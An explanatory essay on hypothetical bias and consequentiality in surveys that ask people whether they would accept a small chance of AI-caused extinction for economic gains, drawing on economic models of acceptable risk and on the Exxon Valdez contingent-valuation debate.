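# Hypothetical bias and consequentiality in survey questions about accepting AI catastrophe risk

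## The survey question and the terms needed to judge it

Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between the answers people give when nothing is at stake and the choices they make when the outcome is real. Economists met the problem in surveys that asked what people would pay for things not sold in shops, such as clean rivers, hunting permits and the prevention of oil spills. The same problem now affects surveys about artificial intelligence, some of which ask whether people would accept a chance of catastrophe in return for faster growth, new cures or an advantage over a rival country. The answers usually have no consequences, and it is not yet known whether they match what the same people would choose if the choice were real.

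One example can stand for the whole family:

> A programme of AI development would raise average income by half within twenty years and would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. Should it go ahead?

"By half" has to mean 50% more than people would have earned without the programme. American incomes have grown at about 2% a year for a century and a half, which compounds to almost 49% over twenty years. A respondent who took 50% to be the total increase over twenty years would therefore be weighing extinction against income growth they could expect without the programme.

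### Why anyone asks

Nobody buys or sells a 1% chance that everyone dies at once, so this trade has no market price. Markets do price small risks to individuals, since dangerous jobs pay more and drivers spend extra on safer cars. Economists use choices like these to estimate the value of a statistical life, the sum that a group of people would together give up to prevent one expected death among them.

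Economists can still try to calculate an acceptable risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who compares two futures. Without advanced AI, consumption per person grows at 2% a year. With it, consumption grows at 10% a year, but at the moment of adoption everyone dies with probability δ. The planner goes ahead if the welfare of the AI future, multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, exceeds the welfare of the ordinary one. That gives a cutoff:

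δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

δ* is the cutoff below which a risk is worth taking. It depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure by the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is almost exactly 1 (close to "log utility", where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing without limit), the cutoff is 35%. When the coefficient is 3, wellbeing has a ceiling that people in rich countries are already fairly near, and the cutoff drops to 1.9%. Both cases use the same growth rate and the same value of a year of life today.

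Those two figures assume that AI's only benefit is growth. If AI also halved the death rate, the cutoff at a coefficient of 3 would rise from 1.9% to 26.5%, because longer lives and extinction risk are measured in the same units and the ceiling on consumption matters less. Survey respondents who are promised cures are therefore considering a very different bargain from those who are promised income.

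Jones does not calculate a cutoff for a bargain as modest as the one in the example, but his formula can be applied to it. If the extra half arrives evenly over twenty years and is permanent, and his other settings stay the same, the cutoff is roughly 4.6% with log utility, 1.8% with a coefficient of 2 and 0.9% with a coefficient of 3. The example's 1% falls inside the disputed range, so a textbook planner could answer yes or no, and the model cannot be used to show that a respondent's answer is wrong.

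Other models widen the range. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, and they discount the future at 3%. Their planner accepts an extinction risk of about 45% when risk aversion is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. Jones's planner, also with a risk aversion of 2, accepts 4.9%, even though growth is slower in that model. This gap comes from how the models value being alive. Jones starts from a value of statistical life of around $10 million, which makes a year of life worth about six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of utility at bare subsistence, and their results imply that a year of life is then worth something like 47,000 years of consumption when risk aversion is 2. A model can't produce this value itself, so it has to come from what people choose or what they say.

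People's choices in markets also may not carry over to extinction risk. Jones concedes that his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people feel the two should count differently. Growiec and Prettner argue that they might differ because when individuals die, others can have children and the species goes on. People may therefore sensibly take risks with their own lives that humanity should not take with its existence, and a roofer's wage premium does not measure this difference.

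Researchers have to ask people for their views, because the companies' conduct does not reveal them either. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI laboratories do not bear the consequences of the risk they place on everyone else. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and chief executives whose careers suggest an exceptional tolerance for existential risk.

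### Stated and revealed preferences

Researchers infer stated preferences from what people say in a survey, and revealed preferences from what people buy, do or vote for. Answering yes to the example question would state a preference, while taking a pay cut to move to a country that had banned the programme would reveal one.

Contingent valuation is a survey method that describes a good or policy not sold in any market and asks whether the respondent would pay a given price for it. The example has the same form, but it asks about accepting a risk of death, where the classic surveys asked about paying a tax or fee. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, call stated-preference methods the only known approach where data on real choices do not exist. Courts and governments have relied on them for that reason, most famously in the dispute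 over damages from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The lack of an alternative does not show that the methods work, and economists have argued about their validity ever since that dispute.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain something good or avoid something bad. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for giving up something good or bearing something bad. Jones uses willingness to pay when he multiplies a 1% risk of death by a $10 million value of life and concludes that a person would give $100,000 to eliminate the risk. The example instead concerns willingness to accept, because it offers people income and asks whether the income is enough to make them bear the risk. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report that studies consistently find higher values for willingness to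 accept than for willingness to pay. People surveyed might well refuse to pay $100,000 in tax to remove a 1% risk of extinction, and the same people might refuse to take on that risk for $100,000.

### Bias, incentives and consequences

Suppose 60% of a sample say yes to the example question, but only 45% of the same population would vote yes in a referendum that actually decided the matter. The hypothetical bias would be 15 percentage points. A researcher needs both numbers to measure the bias, but here has only the first. Haghani and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem for products and services that do not exist yet, where there are no real choices to compare with the hypothetical ones.

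Some of the gap may come from carelessness or good intentions, and some from strategic answers. Economists call a question incentive compatible if a truthful answer serves the respondent's own interest at least as well as any other. Suppose the survey asked people to name the highest risk they would accept, and a government planned to act on the average. A woman whose honest limit is 2%, and who expects her neighbours to say 10%, does best by answering zero to pull the average down. A yes or no question about a fixed 1% risk would prevent her from exaggerating in this way, though theorists require further conditions before they call such a question incentive compatible.

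One of those conditions is consequentiality, which means that the answer must be able to affect an outcome the respondent cares about. Johnston and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a truthful answer to be the respondent's best choice. The definition from Carson and Groves (2007), quoted in Zawojska (2019), requires the respondent to see the survey results as potentially influencing an agency and to care what the agency does.

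Consequentiality has two parts, and a respondent in the example could easily have one without the other. Policy consequentiality is the respondent's belief that the survey may influence whether the policy is adopted. A respondent who thinks a ministry will read the results before it licenses the programme has this belief, but someone answering an online poll for a gift voucher probably does not. Payment consequentiality is the respondent's belief that he or she will bear the stated cost if the policy is adopted. In an ordinary survey the cost is money, and a respondent may hope that other taxpayers will cover it. In the example, the respondent would instead bear a share of the 1% risk, which no living person can pass to anyone else.

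Payment consequentiality still requires the respondent to believe that a yes would increase the danger he faces. Someone who thinks AI could never kill anyone expects no added danger from saying yes. Someone who thinks another country will build the same system regardless expects to face the danger whichever way he answers, so a yes adds little to the danger he already expects.

Zawojska, Bartczak and Czajkowski (2018), in *Disentangling the Effects of Policy and Payment Consequentiality and Risk Attitudes*, interviewed people in Poland about building wind, solar and biomass plants near their homes, with a change in the electricity bill as the cost. They asked separately whether respondents believed the survey would influence policy and whether they believed they would really face the higher bill. Both beliefs were associated with more interest in having the project built. But people who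 expected the survey to influence policy gave less weight to the cost and were willing to pay more, while people who expected to face the higher bill gave more weight to it and were willing to pay less. A single question on whether "this survey matters" would therefore mix two beliefs that are linked to opposite changes in willingness to pay. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so other differences between respondents may account for part of the pattern.

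### Likelihood, worry and acceptance

Reports on public opinion about AI risk often run together three kinds of question that have different answers.

A likelihood question asks for a forecast. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. Two researchers who both say 5% can still disagree about what to do, because one would accept a 10% risk for the benefits and the other would not accept 1%. The forecast can also be hard to interpret. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in such a survey, and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it named no mechanism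 for extinction and left the capabilities of the imagined AI unclear. Surveys of the general public ask for forecasts too. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans which threat was most likely to end humanity.

A question about worry measures a feeling, which has no natural unit, and offers no benefit to weigh against the risk. Parents worry when a child flies alone for the first time, but they still buy the ticket. Someone who has never thought about AI may feel no worry about it, yet still vote no when told of a 1% chance of extinction.

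An acceptance question, such as the example, states both the risk and the benefit and asks for a decision. The answer can't be interpreted without the benefit, because a person might accept a 1% risk for a cure for cancer but not for a better search engine. The question also states the likelihood of catastrophe, but people already have their own estimates. At the public event at Harvard described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median audience member already put the danger between 40% and 60%. It is doubtful that such a person could assume 1% when told to. In scenario rejection, a respondent does not believe the policy, cost or probability described and answers a different question from the one asked. This is common even with plain sums of money. Zawojska and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which 42% and 67% of participants doubted that the stated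 cost would be the actual cost.

Readers easily confuse the risk a person would accept with the risk that person expects, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found. While working at OpenAI, he wrote on his blog about his "Faust parameter", the largest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's deepest questions. He thought it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this as his estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and one asked why he thought the probability was only 2%. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said so. He then gave a forecast for a narrower event, that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and it also came out at around 2%. The two numbers agree by coincidence. If his forecast had been 20%, his Faust parameter could still have been 2%,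 and he would have had grounds to oppose AI research, which he in fact wanted to continue with extreme caution.

Jones's cutoffs can be misread in a related way. They are the risks a planner ought to accept, given an assumed utility function. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, is about right in describing them as ideal Faust parameters. But a plain-language account of the same work from Stanford's business school presented them as a finding about what "people would accept", although Jones had not surveyed anyone.

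### Three views of a yes

Economists and psychologists who study such surveys disagree about what to make of the 60% who said yes.

Sceptics hold that the figure reflects an attitude towards AI, or towards progress in general, rather than a preference about the trade. The economist Scott summed up this view in 1965 in a line that Johnston and colleagues quote: "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response."

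People who trust incentives think the 60% figure is credible if respondents believed their answers could influence the decision and expected to bear the cost. Otherwise, they think a researcher can learn very little from it.

Those who think survey answers can be corrected believe that people have a preference but misreport it in a fairly regular way. They therefore think that careful wording beforehand, or an adjustment for unsure answers afterwards, can bring the 60% close to the result of a real vote.

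## The view that unpriced answers do not reveal preferences

Scott's quip dates from 1965, but the sceptics built their full case later, in a dispute over an oil spill. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could add up their lost catch, but people who would never visit the Sound also cared what happened to it. Economists call the value these people place on it passive-use value. That same year a federal appeals court ruled that governments could claim compensation for lost passive-use value if it could be measured reliably. Passive-use value doesn't show up in people's spending, so the State of Alaska paid for a survey to measure it.

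### The Exxon Valdez survey

Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, report spending eighteen months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a national sample of homes, and 75% of eligible households took part. Interviewers spent almost half of the 40-minute interview presenting maps of the Sound, the number of dead birds of each species, and a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost the household a one-time extra federal tax payment, the amount of which was set at random. The share voting for the plan was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

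The researchers asked a follow-up question at a higher or lower price and estimated that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households and got $2.8 billion. They had tried to keep the figure low, for example by counting "not sure" as a no and by using the median instead of the mean, which was $97 in the same statistical model. Exxon later settled for $1 billion in damages, on top of more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. Hausman and two co-authors put the value of lost recreation in the Sound at $4 million, so nearly all of the $2.8 billion depended on whether people meant what they told the interviewers.

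Even with this much preparation, many respondents did not answer the exact question. About half thought the next spill would do either more or less damage than the interviewer had described, and about a third doubted that the escort ships would prevent much of it. When the researchers adjusted for both beliefs, and for people who protested that Exxon should pay, the median rose from $30 to $48. The example question about AI describes its programme in a single sentence, and a 1% chance of extinction is much harder to believe in than a programme of escort ships.

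### The NOAA panel

Exxon also funded research, and its researchers concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for damage claims after oil spills, asked a panel of five economists and a survey researcher to assess whether the method was reliable. In their *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), Arrow, Solow and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. They agreed that people overstate what they would pay when no payment follows, and they saw no mechanical way to correct for it.

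The panel rejected the more extreme claim that the answers contain no information. It concluded that a survey meeting strict conditions could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Researchers should draw a random sample and interview people in person, or at least by telephone. They should put the question as a yes or no vote on a tax, allow people to decline to answer, and ask voters for their reasons. They should also remind respondents of similar places the spill had not harmed and of other things the money could buy. The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers and said it would judge a survey unreliable if respondents did not believe the scenario or if their answers barely changed with the size of the damage.

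The example question takes the form of a vote, but it does not mention any alternative, such as a slower programme with less risk. It also concerns willingness to accept, whereas the panel told researchers to ask about willingness to pay because it expected respondents to exaggerate the compensation they would need.

The panel worried that respondents who think about one programme at a time forget their budget. A household that says it would pay $50 to prevent one oil spill might say the same about the next spill and the one after, until its promises exceeded its income. Accepted risks can accumulate in the same way. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of extinction for one AI programme might accept the same terms for a second, or for a new biotechnology. If their risks were independent, fifty such programmes would carry a 39% chance that at least one of them killed everyone. A household that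 overspent on oil spills would find out when the bills arrived, but a respondent would get no similar warning about the accumulated risk.

### Overstatement, and the gap between paying and accepting

Criticism continued after the panel's guarded approval. In *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) argued that where no market outcome exists for comparison, survey answers are credible only if they are consistent with one another. They reported that the answers had failed such tests and concluded that the method was unfit for damage claims or cost-benefit analysis. After millions of dollars of further research, Hausman (2012) called contingent valuation "hopeless". He cited three problems: hypothetical bias, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and embedding, in which the value people state for a good depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of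 something larger.

Both sides had financial backing. Hausman had edited the volume of research that Exxon sponsored, and Richard Carson, who wrote the main defence, had led the economic part of the government's case against the company.

Hausman's charge of hypothetical bias is that people say yes too often because a yes costs them nothing. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, concedes this for "purely hypothetical" exercises, but argues that a good survey removes the upward bias by persuading people that the government may act on their answers and can make them pay. This defence does not cover the example question as it stands, because nothing in the question suggests that anyone will act on the answer. Carson and Hausman could therefore agree that the resulting 60% might be too high or otherwise wrong.

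Carson has a better answer on the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Economic theory predicts a large gap when people cannot choose how much of a good they get and can buy little that would replace it. Experiments with real transactions find gaps about as large as those in surveys. According to Carson, *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012) adds that the theory predicts a wider gap once it allows for choices over time.

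Extinction is close to the limiting case of this argument. A woman with $200,000 can pay at most that much to remove a 1% risk, but there is no limit to what she could demand for accepting it. She could be willing to pay $20,000 to remove the risk and still refuse $2 million to take it on without being confused. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that people who answer questions about AI are dishonest or lack good sense.

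It still makes the answers hard to use, because a researcher has to choose which question to ask. If the public has a right to be safe from the programme, willingness to accept is the correct measure, but the panel thought people overstate it. Carson and his colleagues avoided asking about it in the Exxon Valdez survey because respondents tend to find the question implausible, since they do not believe that a public good is theirs to sell. Asking people what they would pay to stop the programme would be easier, but it would treat the developers as already entitled to expose everyone to the risk.

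### Birds and the scope test

In the most famous evidence for embedding, William Desvousges and colleagues surveyed people in a shopping mall about preventing the deaths of migratory birds in oil-filled ponds. One group was asked about saving 2,000 birds, another about 20,000 and a third about 200,000. The average amount people said they would pay was about the same in all three groups. An earlier study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found that people said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

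A scope test checks whether answers change when the size of the benefit or the risk changes. Some levelling off is reasonable, since the second thousand birds may matter less to someone than the first. But Arrow and colleagues could not see how a consistent person would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and nothing for the next 198,000.

Defenders point out that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have treated these as roughly the same. He reports that Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a similar setting with losses of 1% and 10%, and found a sizeable difference in what people would pay. The wording explains a good part of the result but not all of it, because 2% is still at least twice "much less than 1%", and respondents who looked only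 at the percentages had some reason to pay more.

Carson also counted thirty experiments in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same good and gave significantly different answers. In two large surveys with in-person interviews, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger good. These results refute the claim that surveys can never detect scope. The count does not measure how often such tests fail, though, and Carson identifies two situations where failures are common: people often misunderstand low-probability risks, and they find it hard to value one product of a programme that has several. The example question concerns a low-probability risk, and a version that promised cures as well as income would have both problems.

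Researchers could easily run a scope test of the example by telling one group that the risk was 0.1%, another 1% and another 10%. All of Jones's cutoffs for this bargain lie between 0.1% and 10%, so his planner would accept it at the lowest risk and reject it at the highest. If 60% of people accepted it at both, their answers could hardly be a judgement about the trade described.

The test is less clear for people who say no. Someone who believes that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence would sincerely refuse both a 0.1% risk and a 10% risk. Carson suggests that when people's answers don't vary with scope, researchers should consider that scope may not matter to them. This is more persuasive for extinction than for birds, since many people refuse to accept some harms whatever they are offered in return. To separate these principled refusals from answers by people who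 did not take in the number, researchers would have to ask respondents for their reasons.

### Whether the parts add up

*Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop, 2018) describes a more serious inconsistency that Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found in a telephone survey around Vancouver. They asked one group to value a long list of environmental services, then to say how much of that sum should go to preparing for disasters, and how much of that to rescue equipment and staff. A second group started with disaster preparation. A third group valued only the rescue equipment and staff. The table gives the average answers.

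| Service | Started with the full list | Started with disaster preparation | Rescue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | not asked | not asked |
| Disaster preparation | $29 | $152 | not asked |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People named a similar sum for whichever good they were asked about first. Respondents valued the same rescue teams at $123 when asked about them alone and at $14 when the teams came at the end of a list. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, and that a good cause of almost any size would provide it.

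Carson disputes the inference from the falling values, arguing that order should matter because someone who has just committed money to one good has less left for the next and may also need the next one less. He adds that politicians fight over the order of votes on proposals for the same reason. This may explain some of the drop from $123 to $14, but it does little to explain why respondents valued the full list no more than rescue teams alone.

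Diamond and Hausman wanted a stricter check than the scope test. In an adding-up test, researchers divide a good into two parts, A and B, and compare three values:

value of A and B together = value of A + value of B to someone who already has A and has paid for it

Suppose people say they would pay $40 for A and B together, $30 for A alone, and $30 for B once they had A. Their answers would pass a scope test, because $40 is more than $30, but fail the adding-up test, because the parts come to $60. In 1994, Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such tests. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train took up the adding-up test in later work on whether answers change enough as a good gets larger.

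Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, dispute Hausman's reading of the evidence, and Whitehead (2013), a co-author of that paper, sees little support for treating adding-up as the decisive test. Carson objects that the test requires people to imagine that they already own A and have paid for it before they value B. He also cites an experiment in which students failed the test with coffee and pizza, both familiar goods, so the failure is not limited to surveys or the environment. It still matters more in a survey, because a café can see what its customers pay, even if they are inconsistent, while a government relying only on a survey has just people's answers.

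In the AI example, the parts would be portions of the risk. One group would name the smallest rise in income for which they would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe. A second group would do the same for a half-percent risk, and a third for another half percent after already accepting the first. The third group would have to imagine a world where people had already taken one such risk, which most people would find much harder than imagining they already owned a coffee.

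A simpler experiment could follow Kahneman and Knetsch's design. Researchers could ask one group how much extinction risk they would accept from AI alone, and another how much they would accept from all new technologies together and then what share of that risk AI should have. If the answers followed the pattern found in Vancouver, one group's acceptable risk from AI might be several times the other's, and researchers would have no basis for choosing either figure over the other as the public's limit.

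### Preferences made during the interview

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff offer a deeper explanation for these failures. Surveys are designed to bring out preferences that respondents are assumed to have already, but Slovic and Fischhoff argue that people have such preferences mainly for familiar choices, such as which bread to buy. When people face something new, they construct a preference on the spot, using whatever the question puts in front of them. On this view, the Vancouver respondents did not misreport the value they placed on rescue teams, because they had not formed one before the survey call.

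Some of the evidence comes from asking for the same preference in two ways. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that people reveal different values when they choose between options than when they name an amount that would make two options equal. A respondent might accept a 1% risk of extinction for 50% more income, then say it would take 200% more income to make the risk just acceptable. Small changes of wording also matter. Arrow and colleagues note that people agree less often with "forbidding" an action than with "not allowing" it. On AI, "Should it go ahead?" and "Should the government stop it?" could easily produce different majorities.

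Carson accepts that different formats give different values, but says that marketing researchers and experimental economists find the same thing. He attributes much of the variation to incentives, because each format gives people different reasons to answer truthfully or not. He could also point out that when a different organisation repeated the Exxon Valdez survey nationally two years later, the estimates were almost identical.

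Stability rules out random answering, but it does not show that people had a preference before the interview, since the same maps, photographs and explanations could lead similar people to construct the same one. Their answers need not be worthless, however. Jurors have no opinion about a defendant before the trial, and the verdict they reach after hearing the evidence is better than a guess made before it. The value of a constructed preference depends on the quality of the information and the time people have to think about it.

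This charge is especially strong for extinction. Shoppers can correct a bad purchase next time, and people who live near a polluted river can learn what clean water is worth to them, but nobody has accepted an extinction risk and learned from the result. Making the choice real would not remove this difficulty. Voters in a binding referendum on AI would also have to construct their preferences, so even a survey that predicted the vote perfectly might give a government little evidence of any settled view.

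### Answers that express an attitude

Sceptics also argue that a costless answer lets people show what sort of person they are. This is often called "warm glow", but Bishop distinguishes two meanings of the term that critics confuse. In the work of the economist James Andreoni, warm glow is the satisfaction people get from giving money to a cause. Bishop thinks this satisfaction should count as part of the value, since people have paid for it. Many critics of surveys instead mean the good feeling a respondent can get from supporting the birds, the lakes and the rescue teams without spending anything on any of them.

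Bishop finds little evidence that these free good feelings cause embedding. Embedding also appears with ordinary private goods, which are unlikely to make anyone feel virtuous, and in experiments where people pay real money. The Exxon Valdez answers are also evidence against the purest version of the idea. If people had voted only to show that they cared about wildlife, the size of the tax should have made no difference, but support halved as it rose from $10 to $120. Only 3 of 1,043 respondents said yes to an amount above 2% of their income.

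A question about AI leaves more room for expressive answers than one about seabirds, because people disagree about which answer is the good one. Protecting seabirds is respectable almost everywhere, so social pressure mostly pushes people towards yes. A yes to the AI programme could express faith in science or loyalty to a political leader who wants to beat a rival country. A no could express distrust of technology companies or decency towards future generations. These motives could cancel out or shift the result in either direction, and a researcher could not tell which from the 60% alone.

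Real votes have some of the same problem. One ballot almost never decides a national referendum, so a voter can also use it to express a loyalty with very little personal consequence. Expressive answers may not make a survey any worse at predicting a referendum, because the same people will vote expressively. But both the survey and the referendum could be misleading about whether those people would take the bargain.

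Researchers could look for expressive answers by varying the benefit. If support for the AI programme stayed at 60% whether it raised incomes by 5% or by 500%, the respondents would be voting on AI in general. Researchers could also ask people to explain their answers, as the Exxon Valdez interviewers did. About 18% of respondents in that survey said without prompting that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the escort ships. They were willing to pay much less than otherwise similar people, though they may have cared about the Sound just as much. Similarly, someone who rejects the AI programme out of anger at the companies might accept a 1% risk from a programme run by a public laboratory, but the survey would count that person among those who found 1% too high.

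## The view that answers are informative when something depends on them

Carson's claim that a good survey can remove the upward bias rests on a theory he developed with the economist Theodore Groves, which they published in full in 2007. An earlier draft, written with Mark Machina, appears in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop for American environmental regulators. The three economists argue that interpreting an answer requires first asking what the respondent could achieve by giving it.

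### Questions with and without consequences

Carson, Groves and Machina assume that a person answering a survey, like anyone else in an economic model, does whatever leads to the outcome he likes best. His answer can help him only if the question is consequential. They call any other question inconsequential.

Respondents to an inconsequential question are equally well off whether they answer yes, answer no or toss a coin, so economic theory predicts nothing about their answers. Some defenders of surveys had argued that people with nothing to gain from lying will tell the truth. Carson, Groves and Machina reply that this may be so, but economic theory gives no reason to believe or doubt it.

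They also list some signs of an inconsequential question: a sample that no agency would consult, few details about the good or how anyone would provide it, and a good or price that is hard to believe. The example question about AI has most of these signs.

When a question is consequential, the theory expects people to answer strategically. Many economists take "strategically" to mean dishonestly, partly because Paul Samuelson warned in 1954 that people have a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much they want a public good. Carson and his co-authors use the word more neutrally, to mean giving the answer that best serves the respondent's interests. Depending on the format of the question, that answer may well be the truthful one.

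### Why a small influence is enough

Suppose a government is considering a programme that is worth V to a respondent and would cost her C. The programme has a chance q of going ahead if she says no, and a slightly higher chance, q + e, if she says yes.

expected gain from saying no = q(V − C)

expected gain from saying yes = (q + e)(V − C)

difference = e(V − C)

If e is above zero, the difference is positive when V is larger than C and negative when V is smaller. The size of e determines how much she has at stake, but not which answer is better for her. If e is zero, the difference is also zero, and she has no reason to prefer either answer.

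In the AI example, V is the value of the extra income and C is the harm from a 1% risk of death. Suppose a man values the extra income at $150,000 over his lifetime and the harm at $100,000, the figure Jones derives from a $10 million value of life. He would gain $50,000 from the programme, so if answering yes raises the chance of adoption by one in a million, that answer is worth 5 cents to him. His neighbour puts the same value on the harm but values the income at only $60,000, so answering yes would cost her 4 cents. If their influence were one in a billion, both sums would be a thousand times smaller, but he should still say yes and she should still say no.

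Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) prove this in *Truth in Consequentiality*. They show that, however everyone else votes, switching from a truthful vote to an untruthful one never raises a person's expected utility, so she does not need to guess how others will vote. The result holds even if her vote makes no difference in most situations, such as a majority vote that isn't close, provided that it makes a difference in some.

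Their proof assumes that people weight each outcome by its probability, which they often fail to do. Carson, Groves and List relax this assumption in *Consequentiality*. The result also holds under the weaker assumption behind cumulative prospect theory, in which people can give small probabilities too much weight, according to *A Behavioral Model of Voting in Contingent Markets* (2016), a memo that the Total Value Team's economists wrote for NOAA after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. An AI programme is a harder case because adopting it starts a second gamble. Someone who overweights small probabilities might judge a 1% risk differently when the programme is only a possibility than when it is certain to go ahead, but the formula e(V − C) assumes he judges it the same way in both cases.

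### From a binding vote to a survey

Few economists dispute that a binding referendum between two options gives people a reason to vote truthfully. A single vote matters only when it decides the result, and in that case the voter does best by voting for the side she prefers. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) start from this case in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* and relax its assumptions one at a time.

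First, the government treats the result as advice. As long as more yes votes make the government more likely to act, e stays above zero and the incentive remains. Norway's vote on joining the European Union was technically advisory, and some observers thought the government would join after a clear majority in favour but not after a very slim one. Second, there is only some probability that the government will consider the result at all, which makes e smaller but not zero. Third, a random sample replaces the electorate. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1978 that this does not change the incentive either. A person in a sample of 1,000 may even have more influence than one voter among millions, if the government takes the survey seriously.

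These steps lead to the advisory referendum, a survey question framed as a yes or no vote on one policy at one cost. The result informs a decision-maker but does not bind it. The incentives come from the respondent's power to influence a real decision by choosing between two answers, not from calling the question a vote. "Should it go ahead?" is the right kind of question, but it creates those incentives only if a government will consider the answers when it decides.

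### The conditions for a truthful vote

Vossler and colleagues find four conditions in the 2007 article, and the 2004 draft spells out a further one, the last in this list:

- Respondents care about the outcome, including what it will cost them.
- An authority can carry out the programme and make people bear its cost.
- The question asks for a yes or no on a single programme, and the authority would adopt that programme exactly as described.
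- A larger share of yes answers never makes adoption less likely, and at least sometimes makes it more likely.
- The answer affects no other decision, and people cannot get the programme in any other way.

Together these conditions are enough to make answering truthfully a respondent's best choice. Vossler and colleagues do not claim to have proved that each one is always necessary.

The condition about the share of yes answers can fail if people distrust the authority. If someone expects a ministry to treat strong public support as a sign of ignorance and become more cautious as a result, he believes that e is negative, so he should vote against his own preference.

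The last condition fails whenever rejection leads to a better offer. In many parts of the United States, a school board that loses a vote on its budget may propose a smaller one. A voter who prefers the first budget to no increase may still vote against it because she would like the smaller one even more. The man who gains $50,000 from the AI programme at a 1% risk would gain $140,000 if the risk were 0.1%. If he thinks there is more than about a 36% chance that rejection would bring him the safer version, he should say no, and the survey would record him as finding a 1% risk unacceptable.

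Scenario rejection does not remove the incentive to be truthful, but respondents answer about the scenario they believe rather than the one described. A respondent who expects every government project to cost twice the official estimate should still vote truthfully, based on the doubled cost.

### Payment that people can avoid

Suppose a charity asks people whether they would give $50 to a fund to protect a forest. A yes encourages the charity to set up the fund but commits nobody to paying. Anyone who wants the forest protected has an incentive to say yes, then give little or nothing when the appeal arrives and hope that others will pay. Saying yes may benefit them and can't leave them worse off, because they can still refuse to pay the $50.

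The survey will therefore overstate the forest's value to people, and the donations will understate it. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, object to calling the difference between the two figures hypothetical bias, since neither measures the true value. Voluntary payment can also lead people to fail a scope test, because saying yes costs them nothing whether the fund would protect ten hectares or ten thousand.

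New consumer products create the same incentive. A yes encourages the company to make the product, and the shopper can decide later whether to buy it. Once a product is on sale, shoppers have a reason to seem put off by its price so that the company will lower it. Carson and Groves report that surveys tend to exaggerate demand for new products and to make buyers of existing ones look more sensitive to price than they are in shops. A general habit of saying yes might explain the exaggerated demand, but it would not explain the exaggerated price sensitivity.

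A survey question about a private good can give people a reason to answer truthfully if the new good would replace what they already have. The Environmental Law Institute draft gives the example of a bar that has only one draught beer, a domestic brand at $1. The owner asks customers whether to replace it with an import at $2. A customer who says yes may lose the cheaper beer, so he should say yes only if he prefers the import at the higher price. The AI programme creates the same incentive, because someone who votes for it cannot keep living in a world without the risk if it goes ahead.

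### Naming an amount

If a survey asks people to name the most they would pay, they often do better by not telling the truth. Suppose everyone expects a clean-air programme to cost each household $50. A woman who values it at $40 would lose $10 if it went ahead, so she should answer zero to give it as little support as possible. A man who values it at $90 has to guess what officials will do with his answer. If they will add up the answers and charge every household $50 regardless, he should name an enormous sum. If he suspects that they will charge more to people who give higher answers, he may do best to say $50, which is just enough to count as a supporter.

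Carson, Groves and Machina doubt that many people expect officials simply to add up the answers. They therefore predict many zeros and few enormous sums. Surveys do find many zeros, though Carson and Groves accept that some people may say zero because they really are indifferent. Questions that ask people to name a sum also tend to produce lower values than yes or no questions. Carson and his co-authors see this gap as a sign that people take the question seriously, and their theory has the advantage of explaining why the values are lower.

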